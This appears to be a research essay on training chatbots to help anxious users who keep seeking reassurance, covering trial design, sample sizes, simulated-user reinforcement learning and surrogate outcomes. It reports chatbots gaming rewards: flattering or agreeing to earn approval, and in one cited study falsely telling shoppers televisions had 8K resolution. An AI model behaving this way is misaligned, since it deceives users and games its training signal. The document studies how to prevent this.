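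Instructions to the model may be enough to create the two policies, so a company could run this trial before training anything. But the model has to keep following those instructions when users push back. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users asking a model to change its style mid-conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by around 4 points on a 10-point scale. Models shifted by less than 0.25 points when the researchers had strongly adjusted their internal activity. An anxious user who wants an answer will push hard, so coders should check throughout the trial that the two groups are still getting different replies.

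A small pilot can reveal other problems. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions.

Before the trial starts, the company should publish its main outcome, when it will measure that outcome and how it will analyze the results. Otherwise it could measure six outcomes at four dates and report whichever result looked best. The choice of date can change the conclusion. If Luettgau and colleagues had stopped right after the conversation, they would have concluded that discussing a problem with AI is worse for people than discussing hobbies. A supportive reply may well upset someone on the first evening, as it does in SPACE, so the main measurement should come later, perhaps at eight weeks. Researchers should still monitor distress in the early days and decide beforehand how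 much distress would lead them to stop the trial.

The company should analyze anxious users separately and identify them with a questionnaire before the trial begins. If it identified them by their behavior during the trial, the policies could change who counted as anxious. It could also recruit only people with raised anxiety. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a therapy app trial that similarly required a minimum score on a standard anxiety or depression scale.

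People who leave are harder to deal with. Suppose each policy has 1,000 users and 600 in each group improve, so the policies are equally good. Under the reassuring policy, 80 percent of users answer the final questionnaire whether or not they improved. Under the supportive policy, 80 percent of those who improved answer, but only 50 percent of the others do, because some got fed up and left. The results would be:

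| | Improved and answered | Not improved and answered | Apparent success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reassuring policy | 480 | 320 | 60% |
| Supportive policy | 480 | 200 | 71% |

The supportive policy looks better only because it drove away people it had failed to help. The researchers have to keep contacting people who stop using the chatbot. If they can't reach everyone who left, they can pay a random sample of them to answer and count each of those answers several times. They should analyze everyone in their assigned group, including people who quit on the second day.

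Comparing two policies shows which is better, but not whether either is better than no chatbot. To test that, a third group could agree not to ask a chatbot about the worry. Zhao and colleagues made such a comparison fair by having their control group give up AI too, but for only one day, so both groups consisted of people willing to do without it.

### How many people it takes

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about

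n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance (called the power) of detecting the difference if it exists. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the sample. If 40 percent of people drop out, the trial has to recruit n / 0.6.

| Difference in standard deviations | People per group | With 40% dropout |
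| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 175 | 290 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 650 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 10,500 |

On an anxiety scale with a standard deviation of 5 points, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is half a point, which no individual would notice. It could still matter for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The effects in the trials of ordinary chatbots were mostly about this size or smaller.

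A dropout rate of 40 percent is much higher than in the studies by Luettgau and colleagues, who kept about 95 percent of their participants, and Kirk and colleagues, who kept 91 percent. Both teams recruited through a research platform and paid people for their time. Ordinary users who get a questionnaire from a chatbot company eight weeks later have much less reason to answer.

If people's anxiety at the start of the trial correlates at 0.7 with their anxiety at the end, adjusting for the starting score cuts the required number of people roughly in half, from 1,570 to about 800 per group. But other choices increase the number. To detect a difference of 0.3, Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, more than twice the number in the table, because they wanted at least 90 percent power and a stricter threshold to allow for testing several outcomes.

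Who the trial recruits matters most. Suppose supportive replies reduce anxiety by 0.3 standard deviations in people who repeatedly seek reassurance and have no effect on anyone else. If those people are 10 percent of the sample, the average effect is only 0.03, and detecting it would take about 17,400 people per group. A trial that recruited only those people would need 175 per group.

That smaller trial couldn't show how the policy affects everyone else. A trial with equal numbers of anxious users and others would need about 6,300 people per group to show that the effect differs between them by 0.1. Finding a significant effect in one set of users but not the other wouldn't establish a difference, because that can easily happen by chance when the true effects are the same.

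### Who decides what is good for a user

Any such trial assumes that reducing users' anxiety is better for them than giving them the answer they asked for. Some users will disagree, and it's fair to ask why a company should decide this for them.

Anderson and colleagues argue that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them when it matters. The chatbot would briefly explain why it was pushing back, and users could overrule it. If it detected repeated reassurance seeking, it could slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different mode. Providers would have to disclose what each mode optimizes for. They would also follow up with willing users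 days or weeks later using established questionnaires, and train on the answers only after validating them.

One criticism is that training on immediate preferences is a better default, because it makes chatbots broadly useful and an assistant focused on long-term well-being might come across as a scold. Anderson and colleagues reply that they aren't asking anyone to replace the default. That answers the criticism, but it means the mode won't help anxious users who never turn it on, and they may be the majority. The boy in the SODP case didn't recognize his questions as a compulsion, so he would have had little reason to look for such a setting. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people chose the sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives, and they think offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough.

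Another criticism is that people disagree about what well-being means and that coaching can turn into coercion. Anderson and colleagues rely on choice, stated reasons and the right to overrule the chatbot, but they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people and need auditing. In a trial, the company could go further by asking each person at the start what they hope will change, such as sleeping better or no longer bothering their partner with questions. If supportive replies reduce anxiety scores but don't bring people closer to those goals, the company has little basis for calling the policy good for them.

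The right to overrule the chatbot is harder to apply when a user who asked for no more reassurance later demands it. If one click turns the mode off, it may fail when the user most needs it, but without a way to turn it off, the company is holding an adult to a promise they no longer want to keep. A reasonable compromise is a delay like Karr's timer, which the user sets in advance and after which the chatbot answers. A theory that nobody has tested with chatbots would be a weak reason to override a user's clear present wish, and if the trial finds that supportive replies do no better, users should get the reassurance they prefer.

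Critics also say that following up on people's health is intrusive and that the answers would be too noisy to use. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which also shape people's lives and are audited by nobody. They call for collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who agree to provide it. The comparison with engagement is a good reason to try, but it doesn't make health questions less sensitive. A trial can reduce the intrusion because it needs only group averages. The company can store the answers apart from the conversations, keep them from advertising and product teams, and delete them after the analysis.

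Earlier studies set a reasonable standard for consent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that researchers in the MIT and OpenAI study obtained approval from an ethics board and explicit consent to analyze each person's data, and paid participants $100. Akbulut and colleagues told people afterward which version they had used and let them have their data removed. A trial with anxious users also needs to avoid naming the fear in the follow-up, because a question like "Are you still worried about your mole?" could restart the worry it is meant to measure.

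A last criticism is that companies can address the problem with product settings and reminders, without changing how they train the model. Anderson and colleagues expect such features to keep conflicting with a model that has learned to seek approval. Pressure tests by Kirk and colleagues give that view some support, since models that relied on instructions gave way easily. Still, a company could settle the question for its own product by adding a third group to the trial, in which the chatbot gives its usual replies but offers a timer and notes that the question has come up before. If those users did as well as the ones who got supportive replies, retraining would be unnecessary.

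Requiring consent may also make the trial overstate the benefit for other users, because people who sign up for a well-being mode probably want to change, and supportive replies may work better for them. A company could instead offer the mode to a random half of its users and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. If one in ten accepted and benefited by 0.3 standard deviations, the average effect among everyone offered the mode would again be 0.03, and the trial would need 17,400 people per group. A large company has that many users, but it would have to ask health questions of people who had turned the mode down or never heard of it.

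## Training on relief within a single conversation

Following people for eight weeks after a conversation is slow, expensive and intrusive. Simulated users cost less and can react to every reply, so several research teams have used them to train chatbots for emotional support. Their papers describe long-term goals and delayed effects, but they measure delay in turns, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. The training doesn't count anything that happens after the chat ends, so it misses the later effects that matter for the mole user.

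### A simulated feeling as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to leave a simulated user feeling good. The simulator comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which built it to test chatbots. A language model plays a character with a personality, a recent upsetting event and a hidden intention, which is what the character really wants from the conversation. After each chatbot reply, the language model estimates how the character would feel and raises or lowers a 0-to-100 emotion score by up to ten points. The character can say thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and the conversation fails if it reaches 0. Otherwise the conversation stops after at most ten turns. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

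The training worked well by this measure. It raised the average final score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on 100 test conversations, about the same as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The share of conversations that ended at the top of the scale rose from 2 to 42 percent, and the model lost little of its math ability.

Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in emotion through set reasoning steps. These steps make the reward easier to inspect than a preference model's score. But nobody can verify it as they would the answer to a math problem, because there is no real person whose feelings it could match.

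In practice, the reward works much like an approval signal. The instructions tie the character's emotion to how well a reply fits the hidden intention. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character feels blameless and wants the other person to agree, so the model earns its reward by agreeing. Other characters want critical analysis or help reflecting on what they did, so the reward doesn't always favor flattery. None of the eight intentions is to get certainty about a fear. To add the mole user, a developer would have to write a new intention, most naturally that the user wants to hear the mole isn't cancer. Reassurance would then raise the score by design.

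Wang and colleagues also tried a simulated user who was harder to please, reacting well to 33 percent of a set of replies instead of 52 percent. The model trained with this user scored only 66.4 on the standard test. It also scored lower than the model trained with the easier user when both were tested with the harder user (44.7 versus 59.6). The researchers suggest that a strict user gives a weak model too few successes to learn from. A realistic anxious user who reacts badly to supportive replies might cause the same problem.

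### Credit for each reply

One score for a whole conversation doesn't show which reply helped. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, give each reply its own credit. Their simulated users come from *EMPA* (2026), a framework for testing a chatbot's empathy over a long dialogue. It describes the user's state as a point in a space with three dimensions: the need for someone to understand the situation (x), to soothe the distress (y) and to help the user feel able to act (z). At the origin, all three needs are satisfied. The distance still to go after turn t is

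φ_t = √(x_t² + y_t² + z_t²),

and the immediate reward for the reply is the drop in that distance:

r_t = φ_(t−1) − φ_t.

To include later effects, the method adds up the rewards from this turn to the end of the chat, and counts each one slightly less the later it comes:

R_t = r_t + 0.95 r_(t+1) + 0.95² r_(t+2) + …

The model has four conversations for each starting situation. The method compares R_t with its average at the same turn in the four conversations, because these totals depend heavily on how far along a conversation is, and compares r_t with its average over all turns. It divides each difference by the standard deviation, and the mean of the two results determines how strongly training encourages the reply.

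Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the models on 30 conversations of up to 45 turns, with Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the user. All the trained models in this table learned from the same drops in distance, but their training methods divided the credit differently.

| How training gave credit | Score, 7-billion-parameter model | Score, 32-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 15.7 | 68.9 |
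| One total for the whole conversation | 28.2 | 73.6 |
| Each reply's immediate gain | 50.3 | 78.3 |
| Immediate and later gains (MICA) | 58.2 | 84.2 |

For the small model, scoring replies individually accounted for most of the improvement over scoring the whole conversation with a single total, and counting later gains added another eight points. As the weight on later gains rose from none to all, the average conversation also lengthened from about 27 turns to 32. Zhang, Sun and colleagues consider this desirable because emotional support often takes time. For the user asking about a mole, though, the five extra turns could be patient help or just more answers about the mole.

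### Separate rewards for feeling and thinking

In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that a single measure of relief misses part of what people need. Their training method, NeMo, uses a simulator that keeps an emotional record and a cognitive record of the user. The emotional record has numbers for how pleasant the user's feeling is and how agitated they are. The cognitive record describes in writing how the user understands the problem and plans to cope with it.

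To score a reply, NeMo saves the simulated user's state, runs the conversation a few turns further and measures the change in both records. The reward is

w × emotional gain + (1 − w) × cognitive gain.

The weight w depends on how agitated the user is. A very agitated user has little use for advice, so the emotional gain counts most. In one published conversation, w fell from 0.80 to 0.24 over six turns as the user calmed down. If one record improves while the other gets worse, both count equally, so that a gain in the one the user currently wants can't easily hide a loss in the other.

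Bo and colleagues tried looking one, two and three turns ahead, and two worked best. Looking one turn ahead missed delayed effects, and looking three ahead added too much noise from the later replies. They capped conversations at ten turns, then repeated the tests with fifteen.

| Test | NeMo | RLVER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional score, 10 turns | 88.9 | 74.0 |
| Cognitive score, 10 turns | 69.3 | 59.8 |
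| Average of the two, 10 turns | 79.1 | 66.9 |
| Average of the two, 15 turns | 89.4 | 79.8 |

Reinforcement learning explains only part of NeMo's large lead. Bo and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on replies that another model had rewritten with access to the user's hidden needs. That step alone brought the ten-turn average to 73.5. The scores also come from the simulator NeMo trained on. The lead shrank from 12 points to 3.5 with simulated users whose agitation affected their needs differently. NeMo still beat RLVER on cognitive scores, by 4 and 10 points, on two simulators that other researchers had designed.

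### Ten good chats about a mole

Suppose the user worried about a mole opens ten chats in a week. Each time, the chatbot says that cancer is very unlikely, the user calms down and the chat ends, but the worry returns before the next chat.

RLVER's reward would be high for every chat, because the emotion score is high when the user says goodbye. With MICA, if each chat starts at a distance of 9 and ends at 3, the reward is 6 points per chat, or 60 over the week, although the user is no better off at the end of the week.

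A reward based on changes in distance should be good at preventing this. If the simulator had followed the user through the whole week as one long conversation, the model would have lost 6 points each time the worry returned. Ignoring the small discount for later turns, the ten drops and ten rises would have added up to zero. The model gains from this cycle only because every chat starts afresh and changes after its last turn don't count. The discount isn't the cause, since a gain 14 turns later still counts about half as much as an immediate one.

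NeMo's look-ahead would detect a relapse that came quickly, but not one that came an hour after the chat. If the user felt better after one reply and then asked, "But what about the itch?", the gain over two turns might be close to zero.

NeMo's cognitive reward looks more promising, because clinicians worry partly that reassurance stops people from learning something, and a good measure of thinking might show that the user had learned nothing new by the tenth chat. But the simulator would probably record progress. The user might start that chat thinking "this could be cancer after all" and end it thinking "it's probably harmless, and I can go to bed", which would count as an improvement in both understanding and plan.

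Training would penalize the loop only if the written record included a thought such as "I can't settle this without asking" and the scoring model counted it as a setback. This could happen because the record is supposed to cover how much control the user feels, but the simulator makes it unlikely. The step that updates the user's thinking receives only the previous thoughts, the latest reply and a limit on how much may change, so it can't distinguish the tenth reassurance from the first unless the previous thoughts mention the other nine.

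The simulator also checks whether each reply fits the user's current need, which it labels empathy, a solution or both. For a very agitated user, a supportive reply would fit better than a bare statement that cancer is unlikely. But the same rule would apply to the user's first question, when they need that information. Once the user is calmer, refusing to discuss the mole may count as failing to offer a solution. The model's safest strategy is probably to sympathize warmly and then reassure.

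Bo and colleagues did check for unsafe ways of earning the reward. A separate AI judge gave 97.8 percent of NeMo's replies at least 4 out of 5 for safety, but scoring replies one at a time would not reveal the loop.

### How people checked the simulators

Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked four people to read 100 excerpts from conversations and predict whether the user's emotion would rise or fall after the latest reply. The simulator's predictions matched each person's 85 percent of the time on average, while the people's predictions matched one another's 79 percent of the time. So the simulator predicted the direction of the change about as well as a person, but the test didn't cover the size of the change. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.82 between emotion scores and a questionnaire about relationship quality, but a language model filled in the questionnaire.

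Four college students rated 100 single steps from NeMo's simulator on a scale of 1 to 5. Bo and colleagues found the steps generally reasonable, but they counted a 3 as reasonable. The students also compared whole conversations without knowing which model had produced them, and preferred NeMo to RLVER on most measures. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator only approximates how real users react.

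Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not report any human check of the AI judging. They compared four AI judges, which mostly agreed about which needs a reply had met. But the judge may not distinguish replies very finely. In the one conversation they print in full, it gave eleven of the model's twelve replies identical scores.

In all the human checks, people judged a transcript of someone else's conversation. They could judge from it whether a reply would plausibly relieve the user, but not whether the relief would last until morning.

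### What credit across turns can do

These methods solve part of the problem. Suppose the user worried about a mole gets a supportive reply, and their emotional score drops by 4 points at first but is 5 points above its starting level two turns later. Training on the user's next reaction would discourage that reply, while NeMo and MICA could encourage it. They could help a chatbot learn to get through a difficult moment without giving in.

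The same idea could apply to a week of chats, with each chat treated as one turn. MICA's calculation would be easier to adapt than NeMo's, because NeMo has to return the user to an earlier state and try a different reply, which is impossible with a real person. MICA would still need several users who started out alike and a measurement of each user's state after every chat. Zhang, Sun and colleagues name the need for such frequent feedback as a key limitation. A company that collects feedback from its users only once, after eight weeks, would have much less data for the calculation.

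### A simulated user whose doubt returns

In all three simulators, the user's state changes only in response to a reply. Doubt that returns overnight needs a state that also changes between chats. A simple version would be

W(t) = B − (B − W₀) × e^(−t/τ),

where W is the user's worry t hours after the chat, W₀ is the worry at the end of the chat and B is the user's usual level. The number τ sets how long relief lasts. With a usual level of 60, a level of 20 after reassurance and a τ of 6 hours, worry is back to 45 after six hours and 59 after a day. That resembles the most anxious gastroscopy patients. For someone whose τ is 60 days, worry would still be only 36 after a month. Both people would earn the chatbot exactly the same reward at the end of the chat.

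A model would not learn to stop reassuring people just because the relief fades. In the first example, one reassurance still lowers the average worry over the next day from 60 to about 50, so a model trained on this simulator would learn to reassure the user every few hours.

A supportive reply can do better than reassurance only if it affects the usual level, B. If each reassurance leaves B slightly and lastingly higher than a supportive reply would have, and the supportive reply brings no immediate relief, then reassurance is about 10 points better for one day and slightly worse every day afterward. The supportive reply is better over the following week if the difference in B is more than about 1.4 points, and over four weeks if it is more than about a third of a point. Within a single chat, reassurance scores better however large the difference is.

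The evidence gives a developer some basis for choosing τ, but very little for choosing the effect on B, which represents the disputed claim that reassurance keeps anxiety going. If the developer assumes a large effect, the model will learn to hold back reassurance, but this will only reflect the assumption, as with Williams and colleagues' simulated users. A trial comparing the two response policies could provide an empirical estimate of the effect.

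The simulated user would also need a memory of earlier chats, so that it could raise the same fear again in different words. Most simulated users should stay reassured after one good answer, and some should have a mole that really changes. Otherwise the model might learn to withhold information from everyone.

Finally, developers need to compare the simulator with real people over days rather than single turns. With users' consent, a company could check whether the simulator predicts how long they wait before asking again and how worried they say they are the next morning. Hindsight simulation, in which a language model imagines the consequences of an answer before anyone rates it, needs the same kind of check.

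## Building a reward from outcomes days or weeks later

Even a simulator that follows one user from chat to chat rests on its designer's guess about what reassurance does. Training on what actually happens to people takes six things, in this order:

1. An outcome worth improving, such as a health anxiety score after eight weeks.
2. Users who have agreed to the follow-up.
3. A link from the outcome back to the answers, which takes random assignment.
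4. A model that predicts the outcome early, since developers can't pause training for eight weeks after every update.
5. A weight that decides how much the predicted outcome counts against immediate approval.
6. A check that users of the trained model really do fare better.

A trial of the two response policies would provide the outcome, the consent and the random assignment. Until someone runs one, developers can try the shortcut of having a model simulate the consequences of an answer before asking for the rating.

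### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

When people rate advice on the spot, they are partly rating a prediction. A customer who asks a chatbot about televisions is pleased if the television sounds good, so exaggeration can earn the chatbot a higher rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set out to remove that incentive with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They start from the benefit a person gets after the conversation is over:

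U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r_t is how well things go t steps later, and γ is a discount factor, such as the 0.95 in MICA. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so any rating depends on an estimate of it. The foresight value is the average of U over the situations the person believes they might be in after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value is the average of U over the situations that a separate world model predicts are likely.

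The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the person believes, but this won't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model isn't given what the chatbot said. The world model may still be wrong about the television, but the chatbot's exaggeration doesn't add to the error.

In training, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A world model then simulates how the purchase turned out, and an evaluator uses the outcomes to choose the better of two such conversations. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, served as both world model and evaluator. The researchers trained some smaller chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons and others on comparisons the evaluator made before seeing any outcome.

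The experiments used three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each scenario offered three options with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a course's mentoring. The chatbot could see the whole list, but the customer had to ask it about their requirement, such as 8K resolution. Sometimes the list left a feature unspecified, so the chatbot could either say that it didn't have the information or make something up.

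True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest product that met the requirement divided by the price paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the customer pays $1,500, true utility is 0.67.

These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

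| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a much smaller world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings led to nearly perfect satisfaction but very poor purchases. In one example, the chatbot trained this way said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. The benefit of hindsight training carried over unevenly to tests the chatbots hadn't trained for. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50, but a measure of sycophancy fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

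Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service after deciding and again after the buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
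| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differ, so a company that tested the two chatbots on thumbs-up ratings alone would have had no reason to prefer either. The participants were shopping for a requirement the researchers had given them, and they read replies written in advance, so a choice they regretted had no real consequences for them. The study is still good evidence that ratings collected afterward can distinguish two chatbots whose immediate ratings are nearly the same.

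### Why a purchase is easier to judge than anxiety

In the shopping task, the customer states a requirement beforehand, a list shows whether the television meets it, and one decision leads to one result. The mole user also seems to have a factual question, whether the mole is cancer. But if the world model reveals that the mole was harmless all along, the evaluator will conclude that the reassuring chatbot was right every time, and will rate reassurance even higher than it would without hindsight.

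The simulation would instead have to cover the user's week, including the worry that returns by bedtime, the ninth chat and the lost sleep. A language model can easily write such a week, but it may not be typical. A model trained on many clinicians' warnings about reassurance may generate a relapse after every reassuring answer and a recovery after every supportive one, so training would again only reflect an assumption.

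Anxiety also weakens the method's main safeguard, which is that the world model makes its predictions without using the chatbot's words. This works for a television's resolution, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot says, but a user's worry does. The world model therefore needs the reply as input to predict its effect on the worry, and the chatbot can then once again earn reward with words that merely sound as if they would help.

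The framework leaves one way around this, since the chatbot's words may still affect what the simulated user does next, such as asking again. But predicting that effect requires the knowledge that is missing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a world model may not capture long, multi-stage processes.

### Three signals at three prices

Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals for long-term well-being, which differ greatly in cost.

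| Signal | What it scores | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-answer markers | Whether a reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites another perspective and keeps comfort separate from agreement | Lowest | Replies with these features may not lead to better outcomes |
| A model that predicts the eventual outcome | How a conversation is likely to turn out, judging by the part so far | Higher | It needs past outcomes to learn from and inherits their flaws |
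| Comparison of whole trajectories | Which of two histories ended with less regret or more clarity | Highest | Results arrive late, and each one covers many answers |

Markers are close to the clinicians' rubric, and a developer could start using them right away. To test whether they are useful, the developer would have to score the replies in a trial and see whether users who got high-scoring replies were less anxious eight weeks later. Users who are easy to support may also bring out better replies, which could produce the same result, so the developer should compare the scores between randomly assigned groups.

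Comparing trajectories avoids the question of which answer mattered. A developer can use the same formula as for an ordinary preference model, but compare two users' eight-week trajectories instead of two answers. However, the users differ in many ways besides the answers they got, and the one who ended up calmer may have started out calmer. Matching users on their first questionnaire helps, as does random assignment, but each comparison requires two users and eight weeks.

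Delayed outcomes are harder to train on when successes are rare. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains a model to run simulated businesses and points out that a small group of attempts may contain no successes, which leaves training with nothing to compare. If 5 percent of anxious users recover within eight weeks, 81 percent of randomly chosen groups of four will include no one who recovered. A graded anxiety score is therefore better than a yes-or-no measure of recovery, because even four people who haven't recovered will differ in how anxious they are. The business simulation can also replay the same morning with four different continuations, while a company sees only one continuation of any conversation with a real user.

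### Passing a late result back to earlier answers

A model that predicts the outcome can provide feedback along the way. The danger is that the chatbot learns to please the predictor instead of helping the user. Potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999 that Anderson and colleagues recommend, limits this danger. After each step, it adds

γΦ(after) − Φ(before)

to the reward, where Φ, the potential, can be the predicted chance that the user will be better by week eight.

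Suppose γ is 1, for simplicity, and the prediction starts at 0.40. It falls to 0.35 after an evening on which the chatbot doesn't answer the mole question again, then rises to 0.55 after a week in which the user asks less. At week eight the user is better, which earns a reward of 1, and the potential drops to zero because nothing is left to predict. The rewards after shaping are −0.05, +0.20 and +0.45, which add up to 0.60. If the user is no better, the last reward is −0.55 and the total is −0.40.

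In both cases the total is the final result minus the starting prediction. The chatbot can't affect the starting prediction, so shaping delivers some of the reward sooner without changing which way of answering is best. If the predictor overrates reassurance, its prediction might rise from 0.40 to 0.70 after a comforting answer and add 0.30 to the reward, but the week-eight result would cancel that gain if the user hadn't improved.

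That protection works only if the final result arrives. If the user never fills in the questionnaire and the company stops the sum at the last prediction, the chatbot keeps the 0.30. Training then rewards it for raising the prediction, whether or not the user gets better, so the company should use shaping only for users whose outcome it knows. The prediction also has to carry over from one chat to the next. If it reset each time, ten comforting chats could each earn a gain, as they do with the turn-level methods.

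Shaping can't fix a badly chosen outcome. Anderson and colleagues note that it helps with credit assignment and not with specifying the goal.

### Predicting the outcome early

Economists have worked on the prediction problem for longer, because they often want to know a program's effect on earnings years before the earnings exist. A short-term measurement that stands in for a later outcome is a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one number, the outcome they jointly predict:

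index = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of short-term measurements, and X is what was known about the person beforehand. The researcher estimates how Y depends on S and X in older data that include the outcome, then calculates the index for people in a new experiment that has run for only a short time.

In the simplest version, the researcher multiplies the experiment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight in the older data and adds the results. Suppose that, in the older data, each extra point of worry the next morning goes with 0.5 points more anxiety at week eight, and each repeat of a question in the first week goes with 0.2 points more. Suppose also that a supportive policy raises next-morning worry by 0.4 points and cuts repeats by three. The predicted effect on anxiety at week eight is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.4 points, a small improvement even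 though users worry more the next morning.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the relationship between short-term and long-term results from three other sites. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare produced an estimate close to the program's true effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from the long-term data.

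Two recommender services have put related ideas into production. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to, and measures this over 60 days. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts the 60-day result and updates the prediction as each day's listening comes in. The earlier system could learn nothing from a listener until the 60 days were over. In an A/B test, the new system raised the number of days people spent with a podcast, per recommendation shown, by 7 percent overall and by more than 50 percent for recently released shows. Across all shows, people tried slightly fewer new podcasts, so a company that judged the system by that early measure would have rejected it.

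In simulations with Spotify's data, the method did about as badly as waiting for the full result unless the researchers had first fitted it to complete 60-day records of older shows. A chatbot company would likewise need complete records from many anxious users before it could learn much from a new user's first few days.

Pinterest's system shows how much the choice of outcome matters. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early behavior that predicts whether people keep coming back. They rewarded actions such as saving a picture and penalized actions such as closing one within a second. People returned sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, by a median of about 2.2 hours, and the researchers count this in favor of long sessions. For the user worried about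 a mole, a long session followed by a quick return is a symptom of anxiety. A chatbot trained the same way on the same kind of data would learn to keep that user worried.

In Wang, Ryzner and colleagues' analysis, clicks predicted more activity later when counted one way, but less after adjusting for how much content each person had seen and for that person's own recent habits. A predictor of anxiety should make a similar adjustment by counting repeated questions relative to the user's normal use, because someone who uses a chatbot all day will repeat many questions.

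### How an early measure can point the wrong way

The surrogate index is valid only under three assumptions. Assignment in the new experiment must be random, or as good as random. The policy must affect the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. The surrogates must predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older data.

A rude chatbot breaks the second of these assumptions. Suppose it scolds people who repeat themselves, and repeats fall by five instead of three because users take the question to another chatbot. With the same rise in next-morning worry, the index now predicts an improvement of 0.8 points, twice that of the supportive policy, although nobody is less anxious. Recommender companies call this problem metric gaming. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a workshop of 26 experts. A company finds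 that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, so it starts sending a notification every seven days, and activity on day 7 stops being a good predictor.

In the worst case, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but still makes the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that rule it out, one of which is that the treatment does no harm among people with the same surrogate score. Reassurance might violate that condition. If two users feel equally calm at the end of a chat, the one who received reassurance may be more anxious a week later than the one who received support.

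In old logs, relief could easily predict recovery even if producing more relief doesn't help anyone recover, because people with mild worries feel relieved after almost any answer and are fine two months later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden differences between people can make a change look good for long-term retention when it is bad. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) cites a milder case from medicine, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which looked effective on a surrogate but had no effect on the outcome that mattered.

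Most of the experts at the workshop said that short- and long-term effects rarely go in opposite directions, which is a reason not to assume that whatever users like today must be bad for them in two months. But Sigerson and colleagues also found that the exceptions cluster in a few areas, including the quality of content. When YouTube showed fewer videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. When Facebook removed some of its protections against clickbait for a random group of users, they were more active after a month and less active after two years. If the clinicians are right, repeated reassurance belongs with these exceptions.

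The workshop's other main finding is that it is often hard to find a better surrogate than an early measurement of the outcome itself. For anxious users, that means giving the health anxiety questionnaire at week two or three, since the first evening would be too early, and using the score to predict the week-eight score.

Predictions that are good on average still get individual decisions wrong. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared early forecasts at Netflix with results after two months, and the two agreed about 95 percent of the time. But about 79 percent of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so forecasting "no effect" for every test would have been right about 79 percent of the time. When the early forecasts supported a launch, the two-month results agreed 79 percent of the time, and the forecasts missed 35 percent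 of the changes that the two-month results supported launching.

### Weighing the outcome against approval

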